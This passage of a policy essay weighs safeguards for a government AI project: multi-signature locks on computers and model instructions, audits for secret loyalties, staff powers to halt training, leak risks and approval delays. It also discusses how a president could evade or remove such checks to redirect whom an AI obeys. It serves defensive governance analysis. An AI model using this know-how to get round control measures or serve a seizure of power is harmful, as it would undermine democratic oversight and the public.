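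The surest way to stop the change would be to lock the computers so that they ran only models and instructions that several people had approved with digital keys. This works against a president only if there is at least one key holder he can't dismiss or replace. A member of Congress may not be able to fill that role, because in 1983 the Supreme Court barred Congress from vetoing executive actions except by passing a law. A judge might be possible. Since 1978 a secret court, whose members the chief justice selects, has approved wiretaps for intelligence purposes. Key holders could be chosen the same way, but the court usually hears only the government's side and has refused few requests, so judges in a similar role might not examine requests closely. An ally could also hold a key if Washington agreed. The lock wouldn't help if the project had other powerful computers without it.

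Some safeguards would neither detect nor stop the change. Companies selling adapted versions of the model would still have the old instructions. Limits on military command would leave the new rule in place but reduce what the president could do with it.

If the director made the same change for his own benefit, he would be much easier to stop. He couldn't classify the order by himself or fire the inspector general, and a president who found out could remove him that day.

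A president determined enough to defy Congress and the courts could get around nearly all of these rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still expect removable safeguards to prevent many coups, because some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems right, especially for safeguards that a president would have to remove in public. When President Nixon wanted to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate in 1973, the attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. Nixon found a third official to do it, but the outcry helped end his presidency.

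### Delay, leaks and divided command

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that her rules would slow the project. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her design would probably have to pause until someone learned how. She would also limit how much AI may speed up the research, because research that goes 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of human review.

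Ordinary delays could be considerable too. If the project produced a new model every three months and each of the four reviews took two weeks, it would spend eight weeks out of 13 waiting for the board, unless other work continued in the meantime. A four-vote rule would let any two members hold up the project, perhaps to win a concession on something unrelated. A project with a long lead over China could tolerate these delays, and they might be the main benefit of having a board. But if the lead were only a few weeks, the president would be under great pressure to ignore the board.

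If staff have the power to halt training, a spy could use it for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting junior employees only request a halt, but says the safest policy is to let them stop the run immediately, since any longer pause would need senior approval.

Leaks are harder to deal with, because auditors looking for secret loyalties need the training code and data that a foreign spy would most like to steal. Each person given access is also someone a spy could recruit. The project could reduce the risk by making auditors work on site and take nothing away, but it would then control the rooms, computers and entry passes they depended on. Members of Congress would mostly need less sensitive information, such as the AI's instructions and the auditors' findings.

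A project could let commanders act quickly under existing rules while requiring several independent approvals to change the rules themselves. A commander whose ships are under attack has no time to collect approvals. But nobody needs to change whom an AI obeys, switch off its legal limits, or move its weights to a new data center within the hour, so the delay would fall mostly on decisions that can wait a few days. If a president said that such a change could not wait, the key holders would have good reason to examine it more closely.
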